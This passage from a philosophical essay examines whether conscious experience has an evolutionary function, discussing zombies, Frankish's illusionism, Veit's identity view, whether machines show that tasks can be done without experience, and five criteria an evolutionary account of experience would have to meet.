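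But Gutfreund is right that the evolutionary explanation would be the same if we never mentioned feeling. It doesn't show that the process is a feeling or explain why it feels as it does, so the claim that they are identical needs other support. The function we assign to fear also depends on which process we identify it with. LeDoux thinks that one circuit makes a frightened person freeze and that others, in the cortex, help to produce conscious fear. If he is right, identifying conscious fear with a brain process gives it the function of those cortical circuits, which isn't to cause freezing. If we identify experience with whichever process is most useful, we assume that experience is useful, which is what we were trying to show.

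### Would a function for experience refute the zombies?

Fitch and colleagues argue that if anyone finds a function that only experience can perform, the intuition that zombies are possible must be wrong. Zombies are supposed to behave exactly as we do without having any experience, but a creature that couldn't perform that function would behave differently. For example, suppose that the painfulness of pain is necessary for learning to avoid the place where you were hurt. A creature without that feeling might pull its hand away and shout "Ouch!", but it would later go back to the same place.

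The inference is sound, but it doesn't establish whether experience has such a function. Someone who is certain that zombies are possible can reverse it and conclude that experience has no unique function. Fitch and colleagues admit that their question may seem to assume what supporters of zombies deny, but they think it is too early to give up. People once thought that life needed a vital spark, and biologists eventually explained life as a collection of processes. Fitch and colleagues expect something similar to happen with consciousness. It may, although people proposed vital sparks to explain what living things do, whereas experience is something we already seem to have and want explained.

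Experience could have a function without being the only thing that can perform it, just as kidneys have a function even though a dialysis machine can also filter blood. If experience helps us learn but another mechanism could do the same job, a functional duplicate without experience is still possible. A physical duplicate without experience is harder to defend, because a copy of you that lacked something your learning depended on should learn differently. So evidence that experience does something useful in animals would count against epiphenomenalism and against physical duplicates without experience, but not against functional ones.

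As further evidence that experience has functions, Fitch and colleagues note that illnesses that disturb it, such as schizophrenia and dementia, also disturb behaviour. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because these illnesses affect much of what the brain does, and any of these effects could cause the changes in behaviour.

### Is there an extra feel to explain?

Some philosophers, called illusionists, reject the idea that experience has an intrinsic feel. Frankish, one of the main defenders of this view, argues for it in *Closing the Cartesian Bureau de Change* (2025). Illusionists accept that people have pains and taste coffee, but deny that these experiences have private qualities, often called qualia, beyond what the experiences do. In their view, being in pain means being in a complicated state that detects something wrong and prepares many reactions to it.

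Frankish supports this with a dilemma. If a quality of experience affects behaviour, scientists can in principle detect it and define it by that effect, so it isn't irreducibly private. If it doesn't affect behaviour, selection can't have favoured it. Either way, evolution can't explain an irreducibly private feel. Flanagan and Polger use similar reasoning to ask what experience is for, whereas Frankish takes it as a reason to stop believing in such a feel.

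Frankish presses the point against Veit, who thinks that Cambrian animals chose well by feeling their options as good or bad. Frankish agrees that evaluation is central to consciousness, but asks how a pleasant state moves an animal to act. Veit sometimes writes as though the feeling itself moves the animal. Frankish compares this to a currency exchange in the mind, where something feels the value of a state and converts it into action. He is adapting Dennett's phrase "Cartesian theatre", which describes an imaginary stage in the mind where experiences appear before an inner audience. He argues that no such exchange is necessary, because any state with the right effects can move the animal to act.

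Veit (2025), in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, replies that the feel and the function "are identical," so he never meant the feel to have a power of its own. When an animal feels bad, it is in a state that coordinates its whole body and steers it away from something, and the feeling is what it is like to be in that state. He keeps words such as "qualia" because scientists often keep a word while changing their theory of what it refers to, as biologists did with "lion" when they gave up the idea that species never change.

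Veit thinks the best theory will probably combine the identity view with functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do, but he thinks it is too early to settle the matter. He also says his evolutionary account is in principle compatible with dualism or panpsychism.

This reply gets rid of the currency exchange, but it makes one of Veit's earlier claims harder to understand. Frankish quotes him as saying that experiences "have to feel that way to be functional." If feeling bad is the same thing as being in the control state, the feeling can't explain why that state works. Veit then has to say which control states are feelings, since the parasitoid wasp's rule for leaving a patch of hosts also steers an animal well. He would probably answer that feelings occur only where an animal compares many options on a common scale. That is reasonable, but evidence that such a scale is useful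 wouldn't show that it is felt.

Frankish instead has to explain why so many people are convinced that experiences have an intrinsic feel if they don't. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini simply assume that illusionist views like his miss something, so the two sides disagree about what needs explaining before they consider evolution.

### What about machines?

Robinson, Maley and Piccinini cite the many mental tasks that computers already do as evidence against the strong claim that some such tasks require experience in any creature. This is much weaker evidence about animals, which may do the same tasks in a different way. Mikhalevich makes a similar point about valence. Some AI systems assign values to possible actions, apparently without feeling anything, but she thinks it is harder to show that unfelt value could motivate a complex animal.

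The argument also assumes that the machines have no experience. If they do, they aren't examples of minds that work without it. People now dispute this assumption. In November 2025, Fitch and colleagues mentioned debates about whether ChatGPT should have rights and whether a large language model can suffer abuse. A chatbot's statements about its feelings can't easily settle the question, because it learned to write from human texts. Moody had already accepted that a zombie living among us could learn from us to talk about experience.

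### What would an account have to show?

Shepherd and Bayne, in *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, take the function of consciousness to be what it does for some particular aspect of mental or neural processing. Nobody has to prove that every possible creature would need experience for that task, any more than a biologist has to prove that blood can't circulate without a heart. But to show that experience itself has a function, and that selection favoured it for that function, someone would need to establish the following:

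1. The account is about experience. Evidence that it is useful to be awake, to have information available or to know one's own thoughts isn't enough.
2. Some ability in real animals depends on experience, so that an animal would do worse without the experience even if it had the same information. The proposed comparison between the two sides of a blindsight patient's vision is an attempt to test this in people.
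3. Experience has a known relationship to the process behind the ability. It might be that process, or cause it, or contribute to the same task. If it is only an effect of the process, it is a by-product.
4. The unfelt mechanisms that could have evolved from what the animal's ancestors already had would have done the job less well, or at a higher cost. Newen and Montemayor try to show this when they argue that unconscious learning is too narrow to replace pain, but Lacalli thinks that researchers don't yet know enough about brain circuits to make the comparison.
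5. The difference affected how many offspring animals left while experience was spreading or afterwards, when selection could have maintained it. An experiment on living people can't establish this by itself.
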